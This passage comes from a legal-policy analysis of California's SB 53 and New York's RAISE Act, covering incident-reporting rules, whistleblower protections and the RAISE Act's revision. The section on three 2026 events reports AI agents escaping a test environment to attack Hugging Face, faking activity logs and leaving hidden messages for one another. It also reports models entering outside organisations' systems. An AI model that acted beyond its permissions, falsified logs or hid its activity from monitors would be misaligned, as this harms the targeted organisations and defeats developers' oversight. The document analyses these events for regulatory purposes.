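The difference matters most while a company is still investigating. Suppose a developer has enough evidence on 3 March to reasonably believe that its model caused an injury, but doesn't confirm it until 20 March. New York's deadline would be 6 March. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident on 20 March and had until 4 April. SB 53 doesn't define discovery, so the Attorney General could argue that the discovery came earlier.

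The 24-hour rule applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, so the event must already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. If a model escapes and is about to cause a fatal accident, the loss-of-control clause doesn't apply until someone is hurt. Neither state's 24-hour rule therefore requires a warning before the first injury unless the model has also deceived its developer in a way that fits the deception clause, though other laws might.

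Wiley Rein, in a summary on Mondaq, interprets New York's act as requiring both the urgent warning and the ordinary report, so a developer that warns the police within a day may still have to report to DFS within 72 hours.

In California, developers and members of the public can report incidents through a secure portal linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. New York has the same rule, so neither state has to examine a report from an outside researcher.

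Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Cal OES and the California Attorney General may send them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. New York's office has wider discretion over which government bodies to share reports with, and must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. It can also share developers' summaries of risks from internal use.

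The public will learn about incidents mainly from a yearly summary. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because there are so few frontier developers, a detailed description of an unusual incident could identify the company responsible. The first summary may therefore contain little more than a count, but that would still show whether developers were filing reports.

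Either state may let developers satisfy its incident rules by following a federal standard that is at least as strict. New York would still require developers to send the state a copy of each federal incident report when they file it, but California wouldn't. If both states accepted the same federal standard, DFS could receive reports that Cal OES doesn't.

### Three events of 2026 under the definition

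In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during evaluations. In June, an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. New York's act wasn't yet in force, but its identical definition gives the same answers as California's:

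| Kind of incident | Hugging Face | Anthropic's evaluations | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Catastrophic harm | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Loss of control | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Deception | Arguable | Not reportable on Anthropic's account | Not reportable unless the agent also deceived OpenAI |

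OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. The agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, apparently because they had reasoned that it might hold the test's answers. The law's definitions of weight theft and loss of control both require death or injury, and published accounts describe neither. An unsupervised cyberattack can count as a catastrophic risk, but this one caused far less harm than the law requires.

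The deception clause is harder to dismiss. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, METR reported in late August that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs is a straightforward way to deceive a developer that relies on them to monitor its models.

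The statutory exception for evaluations is narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind OpenAI was running. The exception covers an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which most naturally means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, and the agents' instructions to hack didn't include leaving the test environment or hiding their activity from OpenAI.

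The harder question is whether the deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk. About 700 agents joined an attack on another company without human direction, and a similar attack on a more critical target could do far more damage. But John Lindsay of OpenAI told the August hearing that the incident resulted from a combination of three unusual conditions, including reduced safeguards, that didn't represent normal deployment. This is relevant to the size of the risk but doesn't settle the question, because the definition of catastrophic risk also includes risks from developing a model and using it internally. Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours reporting in a close case.

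Cal OES took the opposite view. Jonathan Snow, its deputy director for homeland security, told the hearing that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He didn't discuss the deception clause, and the hearing took place about two weeks before METR's report made the faked logs public. His answer is the state's position at the time rather than a reasoned ruling on the later evidence. No court has decided the point.

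Anthropic's incidents are easier to classify. Its cyber threats policy manager, Kyla Guru, told the hearing that an outside evaluator had mistakenly left test environments connected to the internet. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access. Claude then entered the systems of real organisations whose names resembled those in the test. Guru said that Claude hadn't broken out of a sandbox, and nothing in her account suggests that it hid its conduct from Anthropic. She said at one point that the models believed they were still inside the exercise, and at another that Claude had realised it had internet access. Even if Claude had realised this, using a connection that Anthropic believed was closed isn't by itself deception.

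Guru also said one of the models involved wasn't a frontier model. If she meant it was below the legal compute threshold, the reporting duty couldn't have covered that model even if someone had been hurt.

The Medicare event shows that the definition also leaves out privacy. Opening another organisation's confidential files can harm the people they describe, but it doesn't injure them physically. A privacy breach alone also doesn't fit the catastrophic-harm clause, which counts deaths, serious injuries and property damage. The deception clause would apply only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

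### What the state and the public learned, and when

Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether the portal had received any reports. He didn't answer yes or no, but said that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic. He had already acknowledged that the recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta came to light through voluntary public disclosure rather than a legal duty to report. After those disclosures, his staff briefed frontier developers on their obligations under SB 53. The reports are confidential, so outsiders can't request them to check whether any company reported its incident.

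Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an automated attacker had breached its systems, but didn't identify OpenAI as the source. A background paper for the California State Assembly hearing dates OpenAI's announcement to 21 July. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July. If the events had been reportable, the deadlines would have been no later than these, assuming that each company knew what had happened by the date in the second column:

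| Event | Developer knew by | New York's 72 hours | California's 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 21 July | 24 July | 5 August |
| Anthropic's evaluations | 30 July | 2 August | 14 August |
| Medicare portal | 30 June, if OpenAI noticed that month | 3 July | 15 July |

The deadlines would have been earlier if OpenAI had understood its agents' role by 13 July, when the period that METR and Redwood examined ended. New York's would have been 16 July, five days before OpenAI's voluntary announcement, and California's would have been 28 July, a week after it. The announcement was therefore fast enough for California's 15-day rule on either assumption about the discovery date, but perhaps not for New York's 72-hour rule.

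The deception clause could have triggered separate reporting deadlines. If OpenAI learned about the faked logs only when METR published its findings on 26 August, New York's deadline would have been 29 August and California's 10 September. A developer can't avoid reporting an event just because it looked like an ordinary security breach at first.

Neither deadline helps if a company doesn't look for incidents. Anthropic found its three cases when it reviewed about 141,000 test logs, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. Until then, it hadn't discovered anything that could start California's reporting period, and it apparently hadn't learned the facts that would start New York's. A large developer's framework must cover how the company identifies incidents, which partly fills this gap, but the company chooses how thorough that process is.

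Voluntary disclosure can also be slow. In September, Mission Local cited a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. If the incident had been reportable and OpenAI had discovered it in May, California's deadline would have been 15 June at the latest.

### The dispute over near misses

A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". One practical reason for that limit is that laboratories run enormous numbers of tests, and many test failures have no effect outside the test environment. If companies had to report every failure, Cal OES could miss a serious warning among thousands of minor reports.

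Another reason is legal certainty. A company can usually tell whether someone died or was injured, but reasonable engineers can disagree about whether a strange test result shows greater danger. Because a large developer risks a fine for failing to report, a vague definition would encourage it to file almost everything. It might also discourage the developer from looking for failures, since each one it found could create a legal duty to report. That would go against the lesson Lindsay drew from the Hugging Face attack, which was "safer testing and stronger defense, not less testing".

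One argument for a wider definition is that it would better serve the law's purpose. In SB 53's findings, the Legislature described incident reporting as a way to inform authorities about emerging risks and help them respond when models develop dangerous capabilities. A September 2025 Assembly analysis likewise described a system for tracking "severe or high-risk events". Yet three of the four clauses apply only after serious harm has occurred, when a report can still help with the response but is too late to serve as an early warning.

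Public descriptions of the bill also suggested a broader reporting requirement. A press release from its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, on the California State Senate's website gave major cyberattacks and loss of model control as examples of reportable incidents, without mentioning any requirement that someone be hurt. Someone who read only that release would probably have expected the Hugging Face attack to count.

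The events before the attack are the best evidence that the definition misses useful warnings. Snow said that OpenAI had detected similar behaviour in the preceding weeks but hadn't fixed the problem before its agents breached another company. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If that activity had been reportable from the day OpenAI detected it, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen by 3 June and a 15-day deadline by 15 June. Under either deadline, the state would have learned of the activity weeks before the July attack.

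A report might not have prevented the attack. SB 53 doesn't authorise Cal OES to order a company to stop a test or repair its safeguards. Officials could have asked questions, shared the report with other agencies or sought federal help. But the report would have been confidential, and its description could have been short, so Hugging Face might never have received a useful warning. A near-miss rule would do more good if the state also had staff who could assess the reports and a way to alert likely targets.

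Mandatory reports would at least make the state less dependent on what companies choose to reveal. METR and Redwood could investigate because OpenAI gave them access, but the company limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. Nathan Calvin of Encode praised their report but told Mission Local that it contained little about OpenAI's organisational failures. SB 53's short incident form wouldn't cover these subjects either, but it would give officials a reason to ask about them.

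New York's legislature originally passed a definition that included near misses. The earlier text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, covered events such as a model acting autonomously without a user's request or a critical failure of technical controls, if they provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". There would have been a strong case for counting the Hugging Face attack under that wording. But deciding what was demonstrable evidence would have required judgement, so the objection about legal certainty has some merit. The chapter amendment, which the legislature considered as *A. 9449*, replaced this text with California's definition.

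A more precise rule could require a report whenever a model enters an outside organisation's systems without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. That would cover the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's breaches, and the Medicare event if the agent lacked permission to open the files. It would leave out failures that stayed inside a test environment. It would also miss some important warning signs, such as a model disabling its monitoring without leaving the developer's network, so the deception clause would still be necessary. Models below the compute threshold would also remain exempt. At the hearing, Guru asked whether that threshold should be lower now that less capable models can also do dangerous things.

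Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents in which models exploit software flaws or enter outside databases to happen more often and have greater consequences. They say that deciding how to sort incident information is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Snow said that Cal OES was still evaluating SB 53's thresholds and would work with the Legislature on any needed changes.

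Cal OES can't widen the definition itself, because SB 53 lets it write incident-reporting rules only to recognise equivalent federal standards. New York's office, however, can add reporting requirements by regulation, including requirements to provide information after a critical safety incident, according to the summary on Mondaq. It could use that power to obtain fuller accounts of incidents that already qualify. Requiring reports of near misses would be more open to challenge, since the legislature removed them from the act's definition.

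## Which employees are protected when they report a danger?

Developers don't have to tell California about most near misses, but SB 53 protects some of their employees who report a danger before anyone gets hurt. These protections are in a new chapter of the state's Labor Code, starting at section 1107. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the same code, already protected any employee who reports a breach of the law to a government agency or to certain people inside the company. The new chapter also protects reports of a danger when nobody has broken a law, but it covers only a limited group of employees.

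### Who counts as a covered employee

The chapter applies to "covered employees", meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It's unclear how many people this includes. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, describes a broad reading that covers anyone with some responsibility for information security, because the theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. It also describes a narrow reading that covers only the safety team, or only the members who work on catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are likely to qualify, but says courts may have to settle the question.

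A company's own paperwork could help settle whether an employee is covered. Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights, either by keeping a notice on display in the workplace or by sending each of them a written notice at least once a year and getting an acknowledgement. A company that sent someone the yearly notice would find it hard to argue later that the person wasn't covered, but a notice displayed in the workplace wouldn't give an employee that evidence.

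### What they can report, and to whom

A covered employee can report that:

1. the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk; or
2. the developer has violated SB 53's rules on publishing, reporting and honesty.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this, not proof, so an honest and reasonable mistake doesn't remove the protection.

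The first kind of report must concern a danger that reaches the catastrophic-risk threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. LawAI worries that employees can't calculate such figures for a new technology and will stay silent. The threshold also fits poorly with the definition of a covered employee, whose job may include preventing incidents that injure a single person. The chapter protects a warning about such an incident only if the warning also points to a catastrophe or a breach of the act.

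To be protected under the chapter, the employee must also report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. LawAI notes that the act doesn't define "federal authority" and that the term may not include members of Congress. The chapter doesn't list the public as a recipient, even when the danger is imminent.

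The new chapter also doesn't protect reports to Cal OES, although Cal OES runs the portal for incident reports. It would not cover an employee who used the portal to describe a lawful but dangerous practice. The general law protects reports to any government agency, so an employee could safely tell Cal OES about a breach of the law.

Covered employees can also call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. Officials must keep the caller's identity and information confidential during the initial review of a call, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. This is a limited exception to LawAI's criticism that the external channels have no confidentiality requirement. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from the public records law.

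### Contracts and the anonymous channel

Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not make or enforce a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. The general law bans such rules, regulations and policies but doesn't mention contracts. SB 53 also bans contracts that would stop covered employees from making reports under the general law. In *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, Kumayama, Levi and colleagues advise developers that they may have to revise their employment contracts and non-disclosure agreements.

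The ban doesn't cover every agreement that keeps employees quiet. William Saunders, who left OpenAI in February 2024, told a US Senate hearing that departing staff could lose all their equity unless they signed a promise not to criticise the company. SB 53 would prevent a developer from using such a promise to stop a covered employee from writing to the Attorney General. But it doesn't stop a developer from restricting criticism in the press, and it doesn't mention former employees. It also doesn't define retaliation, so a court would have to decide whether taking back equity counts.

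Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a reasonable internal process for reporting anonymously. The developer must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, which makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a warning. The developer leaves out any officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

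LawAI points out, however, that the act doesn't explicitly bar a company from trying to identify who wrote an anonymous report, which would be easier if only a small safety team could use the channel. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to have a claim for retaliation. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly, be identified, and have no claim under the chapter if the company punished them.

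### Remedies

Suppose an evaluator writes to the Attorney General on 1 March and loses her job on 1 April. To win in court, she first has to show that her letter more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company then has to prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A redundancy list from February with her name on it might be enough. Under the statute, the burden shifts to the company only after she has made her showing, although Kumayama and colleagues write that it shifts once an employee alleges retaliation.

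A covered employee who sues can also ask for a temporary order before the case ends. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and it must consider whether her treatment would deter other covered employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

SB 53 mainly extends existing remedies to a new kind of report. The general law already had the same rule on the burden of proof, as an older copy of the code on Justia shows, and it also allows legal fees.

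The financial penalty for retaliation is small. SB 53's fines of up to $1 million don't apply, and the general law sets a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, paid to the employee. The maximum is 0.002 per cent of revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, and LawAI doubts it would deter anyone. An employee's lawsuit for damages could cost the company more.

Even the $10,000 may not be available to an employee who reported a danger but no breach of the law, because the general law provides it for violations of "this section". That employee may have to rely on SB 53's other remedies. In June 2026, the California Department of Industrial Relations' list of the retaliation rules that the state's Labor Commissioner enforces, *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, included section 1102.5 but not SB 53's new chapter.

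### Three cases

| Who reports, and to whom | SB 53's whistleblower chapter | General whistleblower law |
|---|---|---|
| A risk evaluator writes to the Attorney General | Protects a report of a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Protects a report of a breach of any law, but not of a danger alone |
| A product engineer writes to the Attorney General | Probably no protection | Protects a report of a breach, including a breach of SB 53 |
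| A contractor tells a journalist | No protection | No protection |

A risk evaluator's tests show that a new model gives expert help with making a pathogen, but her managers plan to release it anyway. If the company promised in its framework to use a safeguard at that level of capability and releases the model without it, the release breaks SB 53 and both laws protect her report. If the framework contains no such promise, the release may be legal, and only the new chapter protects her.

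A product engineer who builds chatbot features and isn't responsible for incident risk probably isn't a covered employee under SB 53. But if he learns that his company skipped an outside test its framework had promised, the general whistleblower law protects him when he reports it, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right for employees it doesn't cover. SB 53 also helps him indirectly, because it turned the company's voluntary promise into a legal duty whose breach he can report. The same applies to a misleading safety statement or a missing incident report.

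Neither law protects him if he writes only that the model is dangerous. He also has to be careful about what he encloses, because the general law doesn't stop an employer from acting against staff who breach trade secret confidentiality. The new chapter has no such exception, so the evaluator can include technical details in her report more freely than he can.

A contractor who writes to a journalist faces two obstacles, because both laws protect only employees and neither lists journalists as recipients. Writing to the Attorney General instead would remove only the second. LawAI suggests that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue that she is legally an employee. A worker supplied by a staffing agency may have a better argument under the general law, which defines "employer" to include businesses that use such workers. But a self-employed tester hired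 to attack a laboratory's model and find weaknesses probably has no protection under either law.

An employee who went to the press would have little more protection than the contractor. Another section of the Labor Code protects employees who disclose their working conditions. That might cover a complaint that the safety team is understaffed, but it would be hard to apply to a warning about what a model can do.

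### How the bill lost its contractors

Earlier versions of SB 53 protected more people. A California State Assembly analysis from the summer of 2025 still described protections for "employees and contractors". Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, that early drafts had also covered board members and corporate officers. He traced the change to amendments made between 2 and 5 September, days before the final votes, which left only employees in critical safety roles protected. The Assembly committee lists the removal of contractors among the changes lawmakers made to address opposition concerns.

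Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the San Francisco Public Press, and LawAI notes that companies frequently use them for safety testing. The expert group that Newsom commissioned had recommended covering contractors and third parties. Removing contractors didn't take away any existing right, since California's general law had never covered them, but it left out people who may be among the first to see a dangerous result.

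The bill's co-sponsor Encode defended limiting protection to the narrower group. Sunny Gandhi, its vice president of political affairs, told the San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people would let more of them use the law unfairly against companies. He said Encode had tried to balance public protection against the laboratories' concern for their trade secrets. LawAI offers another argument for this limit, that employees who manage these risks are well placed to judge them and so should make better-informed reports.

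The law protects reports to officials and people inside the company, but not leaks to the press, and the public can't request the reports that officials receive. This weakens Gandhi's point about trade secrets, because a contractor's letter to the Attorney General would put few secrets at risk. Protecting more people could still lead to more weak complaints, but every report must already meet the reasonable cause test.

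It isn't clear who asked for the changes. A spokesman for Senator Wiener, the bill's author, attributed them to discussions involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details, and his office said it couldn't answer questions about who had edited the text. The legislative records the newspaper obtained contained letters to committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

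The reporting clause covers a specific and substantial danger, which can exist before anyone suffers harm, so the newspaper's other main criticism is wrong. It said employees are usually protected only after harm has occurred, citing the four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. But the chapter uses that list to define who is a covered employee, not what the employee may report. Wiener was right to say that protection applies "before or after". Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy said an employee would need a "crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause, but the statute requires only reasonable cause to believe it.

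Wiener's claim that the law's protections were new is less convincing. He said he knew of no earlier law that protected reports of unsafe practices as well as illegal ones, but the newspaper found federal laws that already did so in aviation, the motor industry and railways. Those laws also cover contractors. California has a similar rule for health care.

### What happens to a report

Protecting an employee doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the warning. LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if no law has been broken. He can pass the report on to other officials, as he can with incident reports, but SB 53 gives none of them a specific power to stop the danger.

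Because these reports are confidential, outsiders can't count how many covered employees used the chapter in 2026. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated summary each year of the reports he has reviewed. The summary only has to include reports that covered employees make under the new chapter, so it could leave out a letter from the product engineer under the general law or a complaint that stayed inside a company. A low number of reports would therefore be weak evidence that employees had few concerns.

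### New York relies on its general law

The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection of its own. None of the ten sections in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* deals with employees. According to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*, an earlier version banned large developers from retaliating against employees who disclosed AI risks, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation for each employee.

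New York's general whistleblower law still protects workers who reasonably believe that their employer has broken the law or that its conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the RAISE Act's final text, preserves rights under existing law. The whistleblower law also covers independent contractors, according to a statement by its sponsor, State Senator Jessica Ramos, in CNYBJ, a business journal.

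New York's general law is broader than California's AI-specific chapter because it isn't limited to employees in safety roles and, as LawAI notes, it covers significant harm to even one person. A product engineer in New York could be protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law, while one in San Francisco probably wouldn't be.

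## How did the RAISE Act change before it was final, and what does it add to California's rules?

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Governor Hochul and legislative leaders then agreed to replace it with a text that has no such ban and takes most of its wording from SB 53. But the final act, which takes effect in January 2027, also sets up a regulator with powers that SB 53 doesn't give any California agency.

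### The bill of June 2025

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the bill. Both chambers passed it on 12 June 2025 (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025). The party tallies in *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a blog post written before the governor decided on the bill, add up to votes of 58–1 in the Senate and 119–22 in the Assembly.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered companies based on their training spending rather than their revenue. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, counting only the final training run at published cloud prices. A "large developer" was anyone who had trained such a model and spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The bill had no lower tier with lighter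 duties.

The change from spending to revenue altered which companies have the full set of duties. Suppose a start-up spends $150 million training its first frontier model and earns $20 million a year. The June bill would have given it every duty. Under the final act it has only the basic ones, and the main penalty clause doesn't apply to it. A company with $2 billion in revenue that spends only $80 million to pass the compute threshold would have been outside the June bill, but it has all the duties under the final act.

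The June bill also covered some models made by knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs to give it similar abilities. A distilled model counted if it came from a frontier model and cost more than $5 million in computing. The final act dropped this rule, so it covers a distilled model only if the model's own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer would have had to:

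1. write and implement a safety and security protocol that described its protections and, in detail, its testing procedure;
2. publish the protocol with appropriate redactions, and send that version to the state Attorney General and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services;
3. let those officials read the protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required;
4. record its tests and their results, when reasonably possible, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests;
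5. put appropriate safeguards in place to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

"Critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a serious crime that a model committed with no meaningful human intervention. If a person used the model to cause the harm, the bill attributed it to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

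### The release ban

The bill's strictest rule barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model where that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The definition of deployment included a company's own use of a model, so the ban could have applied to an internal coding assistant as well as a public product. The definition excluded training, development and evaluation, so OpenAI's test in July 2026, during which its agents attacked Hugging Face, would probably have been exempt.

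The company would have decided whether a release's risk was reasonable, without needing an official's approval in advance. The Attorney General could have challenged that decision in court and sought a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one, as well as an injunction (an order to stop).

Suppose a company's tests show that a new model can shut down a regional power grid without human help, and the company releases it with weak safeguards. The June bill would have let the state ask a court to halt the release. The final act allows the release if the company's framework permits it and the company publishes an honest summary of the results.

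The bill didn't define "unreasonable". Courts apply similar standards in negligence cases, but they usually have past accidents and industry customs to guide them. A judge deciding whether a model was too dangerous to release would have had few of either, and would have had to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against the model's benefits. The ban might therefore have been hard to enforce except in an extreme case, but it would still have given a company's lawyers a reason to object to a risky release that the company's own safety plan allowed.

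### Provisions that the June bill didn't contain

Several legal summaries describe the June bill as stricter than it was. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) says the bill requires a yearly independent audit. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* reports that the March 2026 amendment removed an audit duty and a whistleblower section.

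The audit requirement and the employee protections come from an earlier version of the bill, the New York State Senate's print 6953-A. That version would have given an outside auditor access to unredacted material and required the company to publish the audit report with redactions. Its employee protections covered corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. Lawmakers removed both provisions before they passed the final print, 6953-B, so Hochul's negotiations can't explain the loss of the audit.

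The Davis Wright Tremaine summary also combines the June bill's $100 million spending test with the lower fines Hochul negotiated in December, though no version of the law contained both.

### How a chapter amendment works

After passing a bill, New York's legislature traditionally waits for the governor to ask for it before sending it over, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. For a controversial bill, that can be the very end of the year. For example, a ban on non-compete agreements passed in June 2023, but the governor didn't request it until 22 December, and then vetoed it.

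The delay gives the governor time to bargain, using the threat of a veto. She can agree on changes with legislative leaders and the bill's sponsor, then sign the original bill. Lawmakers are then expected to pass the changes in the new year as a separate bill, called a chapter amendment. Once she has signed, she depends on the legislature to keep its side of the agreement.

Hochul received the RAISE Act in December 2025. City & State New York (2025) reported that she opened negotiations with a proposal that copied SB 53 almost word for word, and that lawmakers won a few changes to strengthen it. Lawmakers had wanted higher fines than she did. Davis Wright Tremaine's December summary mentions reports that she preferred a flat maximum of $1 million, but the agreement allows up to $3 million for later violations.

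Governor Hochul signed the June bill on 19 December with a memorandum on the changes she and the legislature had agreed. In it, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would have imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The changes were to include published frameworks with standardised criteria, incident reports within 72 hours and a new office to receive them.

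Her objection has some merit. The June bill relied on words such as "appropriate", "reasonable" and "unreasonable", while the final act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover. But the final act still doesn't define how much risk is too much, which was the main thing the June bill left unclear, because the amendment removed the standard instead of clarifying it.

The final text omits one promise in the memorandum, that a developer could describe the limits of its knowledge when reporting an incident with a model that an unaffiliated company had modified. A developer can still do so in its report.

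Lawmakers introduced the amending bill, S8828 in the Senate and A9449 in the Assembly, on 6 January 2026. It passed its second chamber on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The bill repealed the June text and replaced it with a new article.

The June bill was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, ninety days after it became law. The amendment postponed this to 1 January 2027, but Hochul did not sign it until 27 March. On a plain reading, the release ban was therefore in force in New York for about a week. This probably had little practical effect, since both chambers had already passed the amendment, which repealed the ban.

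### The two texts compared

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Final act of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the full duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue, including affiliates |
| Smaller frontier developers | No duties | Basic transparency reports, incident reports and honesty rules |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million in computing cost | No separate rule |
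| Casualty threshold for the harm | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | More than 50, from a single incident |
| Safety plan | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework |
| Release ban | Yes, for an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summaries of assessments and results |
| Officials' access to the safety plan | Nearly unredacted, on request | No express right of access |
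| Risks from internal use | Release ban applied, with exceptions | Confidential summaries, normally every three months |
| Incidents | Included some near misses | California's narrower definition |
| Agency that receives incident reports | Attorney General and Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | New office within DFS |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
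| Injunctions under the act | Yes | No provision |
| Independent audit | None | None |

The amendment made some rules stricter. It added a transparency report for each new model and regular filings on internal use. The June bill required a developer to "implement" its protocol, whereas the final act expressly requires a large frontier developer to comply with its framework and makes noncompliance punishable. The final act also lists a model evading its developer's or user's control as a separate way a catastrophe could happen.

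The main provisions cut from the RAISE Act were the release ban and officials' access to a nearly unredacted safety plan. The loss of access has received less attention, but it matters for enforcement because an official who can read only the published version may be unable to tell whether a company has broken a promise in a redacted passage.

### Small differences in the shared text

The frameworks and transparency reports are nearly identical in the two states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical, but California requires a framework to describe how a company "approaches" each of the ten subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" them.

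The extra words could help New York's Attorney General challenge a vague framework. Suppose a company writes only that it "considers outside testing where appropriate". It could argue in California that this describes its approach, but New York could answer that the sentence has no detail and the framework therefore doesn't comply. A court would still have to decide how much detail is enough, and the company could choose a weak policy and describe it thoroughly.

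New York also has more control over how often developers submit summaries of internal-use risk. In California, a developer can replace the three-month default with another reasonable schedule by informing Cal OES. In New York, the developer has to request a different schedule, and the state's office has to agree to it.

### A regulator with rulemaking power

The new office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). It reports to the superintendent of DFS, which already supervises banks and insurers and, as Cooley points out, has experience with reports of cyber incidents. DIGIT is responsible for implementing the entire RAISE Act, whereas SB 53 gives only particular tasks to Cal OES, which mainly coordinates disaster response.

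The larger difference is that DIGIT can write binding rules. Under section 1429, it may adopt the regulations it needs to implement the act and consider new reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The section's examples include requiring developers to provide information after a critical safety incident and to send DIGIT their frontier AI frameworks.

New York could therefore avoid several weaknesses of California's law without passing a new statute. DIGIT could define a "material" change to a framework, which would make it harder for companies to revise their frameworks quietly. It could require companies to send it their frameworks, perhaps including the redacted passages, and ask for more detailed test results than the published summaries contain. Cal OES has no comparable power, so in California most of these changes would need a vote of the Legislature.

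Any requirements DIGIT adds must concern information, so it couldn't use them to ban a release, set a maximum level of risk or order a company to install a safeguard. The act also doesn't expressly give the office power to inspect a laboratory or test a model.

A press release from Hochul's office, reposted by EIN Presswire as *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, promised a new office that would "assess large frontier developers", which may have suggested that it would evaluate them. In the only passage of the act that directs the state to assess developers, "assess" means to charge them a share of the new office's costs.

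It's also uncertain how the state would punish a company that ignored a new rule. The main penalty clause covers a failure to publish or transmit a compliant document required "under this article". A document that DIGIT required by regulation arguably qualifies, but a developer could respond that the clause covers only documents the act itself names.

### Registration and fees

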